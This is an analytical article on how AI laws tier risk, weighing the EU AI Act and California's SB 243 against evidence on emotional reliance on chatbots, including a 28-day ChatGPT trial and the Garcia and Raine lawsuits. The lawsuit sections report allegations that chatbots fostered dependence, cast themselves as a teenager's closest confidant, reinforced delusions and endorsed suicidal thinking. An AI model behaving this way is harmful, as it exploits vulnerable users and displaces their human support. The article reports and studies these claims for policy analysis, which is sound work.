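# Risk tiering by application versus by interaction pattern in AI law

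## How laws decide which AI systems to regulate

In risk tiering, legislators sort products or activities into classes and attach different legal duties to each. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it heavily. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act bans a short list of practices, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems and requires some openness from the companies behind chatbots and deepfakes. Most other systems carry no extra duties, according to the European Commission's guidance on the Act.

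Each of these classes is a risk tier, a group of systems subject to the same legal duties because the law treats them as equally risky. The trigger is the fact that puts a system in a tier, such as its stated purpose, its design, its number of users or the amount of computation used to train it. The duties usually fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or offers it under its own name. Some US laws use the term "operator" instead.

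Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on the provider's intended use. Critics object that this overlooks harms from how people actually use general-purpose assistants, meaning chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Doubao that companies offer for many tasks. The main example is emotional reliance, meaning regular dependence on an AI system for comfort or closeness, to a degree that may displace human contact or cause distress when the system is unavailable. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that comfort from a chatbot often begins by accident during a routine task, and that laws should therefore cover systems based on what they do in practice. Their most direct evidence is a 28-day experiment with 981 people. Legislators in Europe, the United States and China have tried several other criteria for deciding which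 systems to regulate.

### Four kinds of trigger

A law needs a test for which systems it covers, because identical duties for all software would overburden small products and do little to control dangerous ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, argues that the burden on a company should be proportionate to the risk. Older laws do this with numerical thresholds. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue can be exempt from federal labour record-keeping duties, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. The working group concedes that any such threshold is crude. Legislators end up regulating what they can measure, and most risks rise gradually rather than jumping at a threshold.

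Four kinds of trigger recur in AI law. An application-based trigger depends on the task or sector the provider intends the system for. Software that filters job applications is high-risk under the AI Act because of its intended task, whatever technology it uses.

An interaction-based trigger depends on how a system relates to a person, for instance by simulating a relationship or sustaining an emotional exchange. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, takes roughly this approach to companion chatbots. It requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI where a reasonable person could think otherwise. "Companion chatbot" ordinarily means one built or sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika, but the statute has its own definition.

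Laws can also use usage-based triggers, which depend on observed facts about use. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hours of use or signs of dependence would also be usage-based triggers, but they would be much harder to measure than the number of users.

A capability-based trigger depends on what a model can do. Regulators often estimate this from training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) defends compute as a first filter because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it, but would leave the choice of safety measures to later testing.

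Statutes often mix these types of trigger. The AI Act applies an application-based trigger to systems and a capability-based one to models. When the Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, it may also weigh the model's reach, including whether at least 10,000 business users have registered. The Act's disclosure rule for chatbots comes close to an interaction-based trigger. The Act is therefore application-based for some duties but not for others.

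One proposal fits none of the four. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would apply laws on the most advanced AI to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or uses. The California working group is wary of customary measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because small firms can build hugely influential models, and it cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

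### Where intended purpose comes from

The AI Act's drafters took the idea of intended purpose from EU product safety law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces that law's present form to a 1985 Council resolution on a "New Approach" to technical standards, under which firms must meet safety targets but have some freedom in how they do so. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts how a 2008 reform, the New Legislative Framework, tightened the checks before and after sale. The AI Act is a module of that framework, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Article 74(1) of the Act provides that the word "product" in the EU's market surveillance rules includes AI systems.

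The manufacturer first states what the product is for. It then identifies the hazards of that use and other reasonably foreseeable uses, and checks the product against the legal requirements, often using agreed technical standards. If the product passes, the manufacturer affixes the CE mark and may sell it across the EU. The decisive moment is when the product first goes on sale, though public authorities inspect afterwards. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) contrasts this self-assessment with the regulation of medicines, where a public authority carries out the assessment.

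The law can put two similar products in different classes because their makers describe them differently, as a dispute over medical devices shows. The Dutch company BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a device that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles, to researchers in cognitive science, and its marketing said the device was not for diagnosis or treatment. Its competitor Brain Products sold a similar device to clinics and had certified it as a medical device. Brain Products argued that ActiveTwo needed the same certificate because doctors could use it for diagnosis, regardless of how BioSemi marketed it. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), a law firm's note on the case, reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled that ActiveTwo did not need the certificate because BioSemi did not intend it for medical use.

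The court has since made clear that the maker's description is not always decisive. In July 2026 it ruled that blank plastic wristbands for hospital patients were not medical devices, even though the manufacturer had advertised them with statistics on medication errors, because a blank band can only help to identify someone. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), another law firm's analysis, concludes that the maker's own statements about use must point to a medical purpose and that the product must objectively be able to serve it. This test can exclude a product despite its maker's medical claims, but it is much less clear that it can include a product whose maker makes no such claims. The analysis adds that deleting medical language from a product that meets the definition will not free it from the rules, which is somewhat hard to reconcile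 with a test that requires both elements. Both rulings concern medical devices, and how far judges would apply them to the AI Act is an open question, although the two laws define intended purpose in similar terms.

Tiering risk by application works well when the danger arises from a product's declared use. A lift has one use, its engineers can list the ways that use might injure someone, and passengers rarely use it for anything else. The method also suits a hiring tool. The harm that legislators fear, an unfair rejection, happens while the tool performs its declared task, so the provider can test for it before the first sale.

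A general-purpose assistant has no single use to declare. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, observes that the concept of intended purpose "sits oddly" with such systems, and reports that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their policies to limit their regulatory exposure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address that tactic. Under the draft, a provider that presents a system as suitable for nearly any use, without consistently ruling out the high-risk ones, is treated as intending those uses too, and an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this. The draft is not binding, and it covers only uses already on the Act's high-risk list.

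Users can come to rely emotionally on a system even when its provider advises against it. *Digital Companionship* (2025) notes that ChatGPT's developer positions it as a functional tool and cautions against emotional reliance, but users still blur the line between assistant and companion. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose, so a use can be common and predictable without changing the system's tier.

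### The case for sorting by application

Legislators had good reasons to classify AI systems by application, and one is timing. A provider knows what it is building before anyone uses it, so it can learn its duties while there is still time to act on them. The California working group calls this consideration "determination time". It points out that a regulator can hardly expect a developer to have handled its training data in a certain way if the developer learns only after release that the rule applied. User numbers and signs of dependence emerge only after release. The Commission likewise presents the Act's classification method as a source of legal certainty for businesses. That is plainly right for a hiring tool but only partly right for an assistant, because the provider's status depends on how an authority interprets marketing material and contract terms.

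Application-based tiering also concentrates the regulatory burden on risky uses. The same language model can summarise the minutes of a meeting or rank applicants for a loan, and only the second task seems to justify an audit. A capability-based trigger treats the two alike. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* warns that strict compute thresholds could hold back large models for climate research or public health that add little danger. This advantage of application-based tiering depends on the list of risky uses being right. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's tiers as the product of an abstract risk assessment, in which the legislator and the Commission judged whole categories of use in advance. If they left a harmful use off the list, it stays in the lowest tier until someone amends the list.

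The most serious argument against regulating by interaction pattern, at least for emotional reliance, is privacy. An official can apply an application-based trigger by reading product documents, but a trigger based on dependence requires someone or something to examine what people tell a chatbot in private. Counting hours would be less intrusive, but it would catch the wrong people. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines emotional reliance more neutrally, as how far people look to an AI for comfort and help in managing their feelings. It does not treat frequent use or attachment as a problem in itself, and it reserves "overreliance" for use that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that displaces a person's own judgment. A trigger that separates harmful cases from harmless ones would need to draw on the content of conversations or on questions put to the user. The California working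 group thinks that most disclosure by AI companies raises no privacy problem, but it makes an exception for detailed usage data. Even the notice that Shi and colleagues recommend, which would tell users when a chat has drifted from a task into emotional support, requires software that classifies the chat as it happens.

### Three imagined users and three ways to miss a harm

It is easier to compare laws with such different triggers by looking at how each would apply to the same people.

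A is an adult who uses a general-purpose assistant for work email and, over four months, comes to confide in it every night. The case follows a pattern Shi and colleagues describe, in which a worker asks for help with a tense message, complains about a colleague and receives a sympathetic reply.

B is a 16-year-old who does the same with schoolwork instead of office work. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes this gradual shift from homework help to emotional disclosure within a single channel.

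C is an adult who uses a companion chatbot from a small firm. C wanted companionship, and the firm intended the chatbot to provide it.

A and B differ only in age, which matters because many legislators will protect a minor from something they would let an adult choose. A and C differ in the product and in the size of the company behind it. A trigger that fits C's product may not fit A's, while a threshold based on user numbers may cover A's product but not C's. In all three cases, the premise is that the chatbot has begun to displace human company, because otherwise its use would be only a habit and there would be no harm for a law to miss.

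People like A and B are plausible, though nobody has a good count of them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* cites surveys in which 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Shi and colleagues cite a US survey in which around 25% of users do so, and company reports that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. These figures measure different things (people in general, users, conversations), and none shows how many people confide in a chatbot every night.

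A law can fail to address the harm to A, B or C in three ways. The simplest is that the law doesn't cover the system, so no duty applies. For example, a statute that covers only products sold for companionship would not cover A's assistant.

A duty may also apply to a system but fail to address the harm. Shi and colleagues criticize California's Senate Bill 243 for this as well as for its scope. The statute focuses on single interactions. It requires disclosure that the chatbot is an AI and targets acute dangers that could arise within a conversation, but the harm Shi and colleagues describe builds up over weeks. A already knows that the assistant is a machine, so a reminder does not change the nightly habit.

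A law may impose a duty that nobody can enforce. The California working group describes an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance". The AI Act also leaves the first classification to the provider, although market surveillance authorities supervise it. Enforcement is harder when a duty depends on something only the company can see, such as how long a user talks to a chatbot each night.

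## What a month of conversation with ChatGPT did to 981 people

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, jointly ran the 28-day experiment behind Shi and colleagues' argument. The results appeared in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life. They also asked participants whom they would rather talk to about personal issues. That question was not among the main outcomes they registered in advance, but the answers later became the chief evidence for extending regulation to general-purpose assistants.

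### How the trial worked

The team recruited adults in the United States through an online panel and paid each person who completed the study $100. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and all used the same model, GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, one for each combination of three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and three kinds of topic.

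People in the personal-topic group received a daily prompt about their own lives, such as reflecting on what they felt grateful for. The non-personal group received practical or general prompts, such as planning a dinner party or discussing whether recycling slows climate change. The open-ended group could talk about anything. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can compare kinds of conversation but can't show how using a chatbot differs from not using one.

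The analysis covered 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded those who skipped daily sessions, missed surveys, barely wrote to the chatbot or used the wrong mode, so the results describe people willing to chat daily for a month. Their average age was about 40, and roughly seven in ten had never used a companion chatbot. None were minors, so the trial provides no direct evidence about B, the 16-year-old. Exposure was also modest compared with A's four months of nightly conversations. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28.

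### Loneliness, dependence and heavy use

Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, by about 0.02 points a week on a scale from 1 to 4. Contact with friends and relatives fell by a similar amount on a scale from 0 to 5. Emotional dependence started near the bottom of its scale and did not change significantly on average. Its questionnaire used fairly extreme statements, about unbearable emptiness and about always needing the chatbot to be available. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain the changes in loneliness and contact, because the trial had no comparison group that went without AI.

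The clearest pattern was that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, had less contact with others and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after adjustment for their starting scores. The differences were small. One standard deviation more daily use (a common measure of how much people vary) went with about 0.1 points more dependence on a five-point scale. Participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people having a lonely month may have talked more.

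The results for topic are much less reliable. In the main regression, the personal group finished slightly lonelier than the open-ended group but less dependent on the chatbot, while long non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence. The regression appears to overstate the certainty of these results, which would otherwise count against the view that emotional talk creates dependence. It covers 981 people, yet the table reports 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which implies that the analysis counted each person about five times. The paper also includes a model that allows for repeated measurements of the same person, in which topic has no significant effect on any of the four outcomes but the association with heavy use remains.

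In the main regression, people who used the expressive voice finished less dependent than people who used text. This suggests that a human-like manner alone is a poor proxy for risk. However, the researchers had told the expressive version to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", but not to act as a friend or partner, so the result is weak evidence about products that do.

### Whom people said they would confide in

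Preference for human support fell by 10.3 percentage points in the personal-topic group and preference for AI rose by 11.6 points, according to a June 2026 analysis by Shi and colleagues. Both changes were reported with a percent sign, which left the unit unclear, but *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), published in August, gives the underlying levels. The share of the group who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%, whereas a relative decline of 10.3% would have left it at about 74%.

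| Topic group | Would choose AI, day 1 to day 28 | Change in points | Would choose a human, day 1 to day 28 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% to 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% to 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% to 81.6% | −1.5 |

The rows add up to more than 100% because the survey allowed several answers. For "venting/talking about personal issues", participants could tick any combination of a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference. The fall in the human column is more telling than it would be in a forced choice, because participants could add the chatbot without dropping the human. Nearly three-quarters of the personal group still chose a human at the end. If the three groups were roughly equal in size, the fall amounts to a net change of about 34 people.

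The study had no group without AI, but this matters less here than it does for loneliness, because a seasonal change in mood should have affected the non-personal group too, and its answers barely moved. After adjusting for people's initial preference, Shi and colleagues found that the personal group had about three times the non-personal group's odds of choosing AI at the end, and the open-ended group had a little over twice those odds. The drop in choosing a human was significantly larger in the personal group than in the non-personal group, but the open-ended group's smaller drop could be chance.

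In the table, the personal group was already 11.4 points more willing to choose AI than the non-personal group on day 1, a large gap for randomly formed groups of this size. Uneven dropout is one possible cause, since people who disliked discussing their lives with a chatbot had the most reason to quit the personal group. Adjusting for initial preference deals with part of the problem, but the people who left are still missing from the data, and they may have been the least likely to change their minds.

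### Do tasks turn into confidences?

The open-ended group offers some evidence for the first half of Shi and colleagues' account, that emotional support from a chatbot often begins by accident. Nobody had told these participants to discuss their feelings, but when the researchers used language models to summarise each conversation and sort it by subject, they classified 9.6% of the group's conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. The open-ended group's willingness to choose AI still rose almost as much as the personal group's.

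The non-personal group's results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Its prompts were the closest in the trial to ordinary task use, and the instructions allowed participants to change the subject. Hardly any of their conversations became emotional, and their preferences did not change. If tasks regularly led to confidences, this group should have shown some drift.

A defender of the theory could reply that a tense email to a colleague carries an emotional charge, whereas explaining inflation to a child does not. That is a fair point about most of the prompts, but a few were closer to real life, such as rehearsing a difficult talk with a coworker who misses deadlines or deciding whether to confront a noisy neighbour. The trial seems to support the narrower claim that people who can talk about whatever they like sometimes end up talking about their feelings, and that a month of such freedom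 makes more of them willing to do it again. It is still unknown how often people follow A's route from work email to nightly confidences.

Shi and colleagues' evidence for that route is an analysis of posts in a Reddit community about AI companions, many of whose members had not set out to find one. Because the community consists of people who ended up with a companion or took an interest in having one, their stories can show that the route exists, but not what proportion of people who use an assistant for work ever take it.

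### Does one conversation lead to the next?

The other half of the account is path dependence, the idea that past choices make similar ones more likely. A person tries AI support, finds it better than expected and turns to it again. The August paper tests this with two laboratory experiments as well as the month-long trial. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. Regardless of their preference, the researchers then assigned them largely at random to a five-minute text chat with one or the other.

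The final sample was 944 people. The first experiment used GPT-4o, and the second, in spring 2026, used Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model from Anthropic. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that the effect is specific to one ageing model. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

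Most of the gap came from participants who warmed to talking with a human, even though the human was an untrained stranger. Shi and colleagues instead present the difference as evidence that exposure to AI redirects people towards it. Going by the group sizes in their methods section, about 68% of the people who talked to an AI had already chosen AI, and that share rose by only about two points. Among those who talked to a human, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. People did tend to favour the kind of partner they had just had, but on these numbers the effect was at least as strong for humans as for AI. This fits the paper's suggestion that a chatbot should encourage its users to contact people they know.

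Neither the experiments nor the trial shows the effect building up with each good conversation. The trial compared answers on day 1 and day 28, so a steady shift, one early jump and a change that would have faded by week six would all produce the same results. Shi and colleagues found that people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings or expressed empathy were more likely to choose AI at the end. But people who are already drawn to AI support probably disclose more, and so receive more validation.

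Stated preferences are also not behaviour, as the authors acknowledge. The original trial also asked participants how many friends and relatives they had recently seen or heard from, and how many they could confide in, though the later papers make little of this measure. The personal group, whose stated preferences shifted most, did not score significantly lower on it than the open-ended group, nor did it score higher on dependence, meaning distress at the thought of losing the chatbot. Loss of human contact and this kind of distress are the two marks of emotional reliance in the sense that matters for regulation, but a month may be too short for either to appear. On present evidence, the trial shows a change in whom people would consider talking to. That this change displaces relationships is still a hypothesis.

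### Why 3% of conversations can involve a quarter of users

Shi and colleagues cite two figures for emotional support, 3% of conversations and 25% of users, and both can be true. If a quarter of users each devote about one conversation in eight to emotional support, and everyone chats equally often, the overall share is 3%. The share would also be 3% if every user had one such conversation in every 33. A low share of conversations is therefore almost useless for estimating how many people are involved.

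Shi and colleagues estimate that general-purpose platforms handle billions of exchanges a day, and 3% of each billion is 30 million. Most of these will be passing complaints or requests for advice after an argument. *From Reliance to Overreliance* cites research showing that emotional conversations are uncommon overall and that a small number of users account for many of them. Someone like A would belong to that small group, which an average over all conversations hides.

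Surveys cited in the same paper found that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship, while 10% use them for emotional support or advice. If those figures are right, at least six in ten of the adults who seek support from a chatbot would not call it companionship. This is the better argument for looking beyond companion products, which does not depend on the trial, though it does not show that these people are being harmed.

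### Evidence that chatbots help

Some of the 981 people are probably better off. Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which chatbot use reduced loneliness, even over short periods, and one in which it may have helped prevent suicide among students. In the laboratory experiments, among people who wanted an AI, those who got one were about 1.2 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. Many participants chose AI because they expected a human to judge them. People who would otherwise confide in no one may gain support from a chatbot without losing any from other people.

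That advantage depended heavily on which listener people had wanted. Those who had wanted a human did not rate the AI's empathy above a human's, although an automated check found the AI's replies equally empathetic in both cases. The human listeners were also a low bar, since they were other survey participants who typed about 15 words a turn, while the AI typed about 57. A close friend or a therapist might have done far better. The finding applies more readily to C, who went looking for a companion chatbot, than to A, who did not.

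Longer-term evidence is mixed. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (November 2026) notes that some users credit companion products with easing loneliness or suicidal thoughts, while other research links companion use to lower wellbeing among regular users. The paper also analyses chat logs donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters. Excluding role-play, 63.2% of the conversations contained at least one behaviour the researchers associate with overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance or deferring to the chatbot's judgment. Only 10.5% contained visible signs of harm to the user or the user's relationships.

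The participants were volunteers, and a friendship that lapsed without comment would not appear in a chat log, so neither percentage should be read as a rate for all users. In this sample, a regulator who treated every sign of reliance as harm would have flagged about six conversations for each one with visible harm. A regulator could also miss harm. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, which nobody would have seen while the service was running smoothly.

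These studies do not refute Shi and colleagues, because a person could feel better after every conversation and still have fewer people to call a year later. A trial to test this would need to follow people for much longer than a month, include a group without a chatbot and record whom participants turn to.

### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

An experiment with 981 adults could not have detected a harm that affects one user in 100,000. Families of people who died have alleged such harms in court.

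*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a companion product, Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide. *From Reliance to Overreliance* summarises his mother's complaint, which alleges that he had become deeply attached to a character on the platform, withdrew from offline activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner. His mother alleges that the product caused his death, but this has not been established.

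*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide after months of conversations with it. In testimony to the US Senate quoted by Shi and colleagues, his family said the chatbot gradually presented itself as his closest confidant and claimed to know him better than his brother did. The family sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). None of these legal claims depends on which tier an AI law would put ChatGPT in.

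OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It also says he told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. The two accounts of the conversations could both be true, because a chatbot can recommend outside help many times and still present itself as the person's closest friend. Causation is much harder to settle, and a transcript alone may not be enough.

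On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including Raine's, be coordinated so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) gives the number as 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and that it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thinking.

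The proceeding was still being organised in August 2026, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 16 October Tech Justice Law, which also represents the Raine family, announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same court, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

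## The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses

Unlike the lawsuits against OpenAI, which concern harm that has already happened, the EU's AI Act requires a provider to determine whether a system is high-risk before putting it on the market. Most of the provider's duties depend on that classification.

The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, keep automatic logs, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Apart from the rules for developers of general-purpose models, nothing else in the Act directly requires a company to study how its chatbot affects users. This is why critics care whether emotional reliance can make a chatbot high-risk.

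### From intended purpose to the high-risk tier

Classification starts with a system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. The European Commission notes in its May 2026 draft guidelines that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

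Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk tier. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, usually a check by an independent body.

An ordinary chatbot app falls outside the high-risk category for regulated products such as lifts and toys. A talking doll might fall within it, and the European Commission counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health. But software inside the doll is a safety component only if it is meant to prevent harm or if its failure could endanger someone. A child can become deeply attached to a doll even when it works as designed.

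Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment and the management of workers
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

The Act treats only certain uses within each area as high-risk. In education, these uses are deciding who gets a place, evaluating what students have learned, choosing the right level of teaching for them and monitoring tests for cheating. In employment, they are recruitment and decisions about people already at work, so writing an email to a colleague is not included.

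In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Dantas, who sits on the Commission's advisory forum for the Act, says that what these uses share is that someone uses the system to judge a person. This account does not fit critical infrastructure, where the worry is physical danger, but it explains most of the list. It also helps explain why companionship and emotional support are missing, since a chatbot that comforts someone is not deciding whether that person gets a job, a loan or a visa. The European Commission acknowledges in its draft that language-based social companions "are not specifically classified as high-risk".

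A system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk tier under Article 6(3). The provider must show that the system does only one of four limited things: a narrow procedural task, an improvement to work a human has already finished, a check for unusual patterns in past decisions, or preparation for someone else's assessment. The exception could cover software that files school applications by grade level, but not software that ranks the applicants. It never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their health, interests or behaviour.

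The provider makes this assessment and must record it in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules. Article 6(3) can exempt a harmless system on the list, but authorities have no matching power to treat an unlisted system as high-risk, even if it is harmful.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

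### Does emotion recognition cover a text chat?

Emotion recognition is the entry in Annex III closest to emotional support. It covers systems whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about the body or its movements, such as a face, voice or heartbeat.

The European Commission counts the rhythm of someone's keystrokes as biometric data, because typing is a physical behaviour, but not the words they type. Its example of exempt software analyses text to define the tone of an article, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots. An assistant that infers from a user's messages that the user is miserable is therefore not an emotion recognition system under the Act, however accurate the inference is.

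The Commission says in its draft that a companion chatbot may be high-risk if its provider intends it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. It also treats a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results, so a provider could not avoid this classification by arguing that its chatbot shares the results only with the user. The provider's intention would still matter, and the draft leaves it unclear whether a chatbot counts if it was not designed to detect sadness but learned to respond gently to a sad voice.

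This boundary is strange because the same confession might trigger the high-risk rules if A speaks it, but would not if A types it. The evidence on reliance doesn't support the distinction. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, people who used the expressive voice finished less dependent than people who typed, although that result was weak. The Commission says it is concerned that emotion recognition is intrusive and unreliable, especially across cultures. Those are good reasons to regulate it, but they have little to do with whether someone becomes dependent on a chatbot.

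### Paragraph 12 and the assistant that can do anything

The definition of intended purpose is hardest to apply to an assistant sold for almost any use. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, the provider of such an assistant is taken to intend any high-risk uses it has not consistently excluded, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk tier must describe the assistant's limits clearly and concretely in all its materials.

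Smith (2026) observes in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that this reading upsets some people's assumptions about general-purpose assistants. It also fits a little awkwardly with the statute, because if predictability were enough to make a use intended, the Act's separate category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" would have nothing left to cover. The reading and the statute can be reconciled if a predictable use counts as misuse when the provider has ruled it out and as intended when the provider has not.

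The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT defines its intended purpose by deciding what to use it for. A company that uses the tool to rank job applicants may then take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The firm thinks the draft guidelines largely confirm this reading, but it accepts that paragraph 12 creates something like a presumption against providers that market their tools broadly.

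Article 25 partly supports this reading. It covers a business that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, which makes sense only if such systems can start outside the tier. But Article 3(12) refers to the use intended "by the provider", and it is hard to see how a user's intention could replace the provider's in that definition. The reading is also hard to apply to consumers. An employer can take on a provider's duties, but nobody would expect A to write a risk assessment for a late-night conversation. If A's choices defined the purpose, probably nobody would be responsible for it.

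Another objection, which Dantas attributes to the large model providers, is that paragraph 12 would make nearly every general-purpose model high-risk, because such a model can attempt almost any task. Dantas replies that the paragraph concerns how a company presents a system and whether it limits the system's use, not what the system can do. Providers already train their models to refuse to give instructions for making weapons, so Dantas thinks they could block high-risk uses too.

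Dantas is right about the text of the paragraph, but the comparison with weapons is less convincing. A request for bomb-making instructions is fairly easy to recognise, but a request to compare three CVs looks much like ordinary office work, and blocking it would annoy many people who are not hiring. Paragraph 12 also may not require a technical block, since it requires a clear and consistent description of the limits.

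The Commission extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July 2026, and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so it is too early to know whether the disputed paragraph 12 will remain. Even the final guidelines will not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

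The outcome will matter a great deal to companies that sell assistants for hiring or credit decisions, but much less for emotional reliance, because paragraph 12 widens what a provider is taken to intend without adding any uses to Annex III. A provider that advertised its assistant as a friend for lonely people would, under the Commission's reading, intend a use that Annex III does not list.

The high-risk rules might cover emotional dependence indirectly. Suppose ChatGPT became high-risk because OpenAI had not clearly excluded recruitment. Article 9 would then require OpenAI to manage foreseeable risks to health from the system's intended use, and for a system meant for everything, those could arguably include emotional dependence. But OpenAI could leave the tier again by properly excluding recruitment and the other listed uses, without changing how ChatGPT talks to A at night.

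### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 bans some practices outright, and its two broadest bans do not depend on intended purpose. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that distort a person's behaviour by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the distortion is material and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

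According to an analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, the distortion can be either the system's objective or merely its effect. A company could therefore break the ban on exploiting vulnerability without intending to, and the ban can apply to ChatGPT as well as to an app sold for therapy. The analysis cites the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which makes providers responsible for not releasing systems, including general-purpose ones, that are reasonably likely to behave in a banned way. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which also describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

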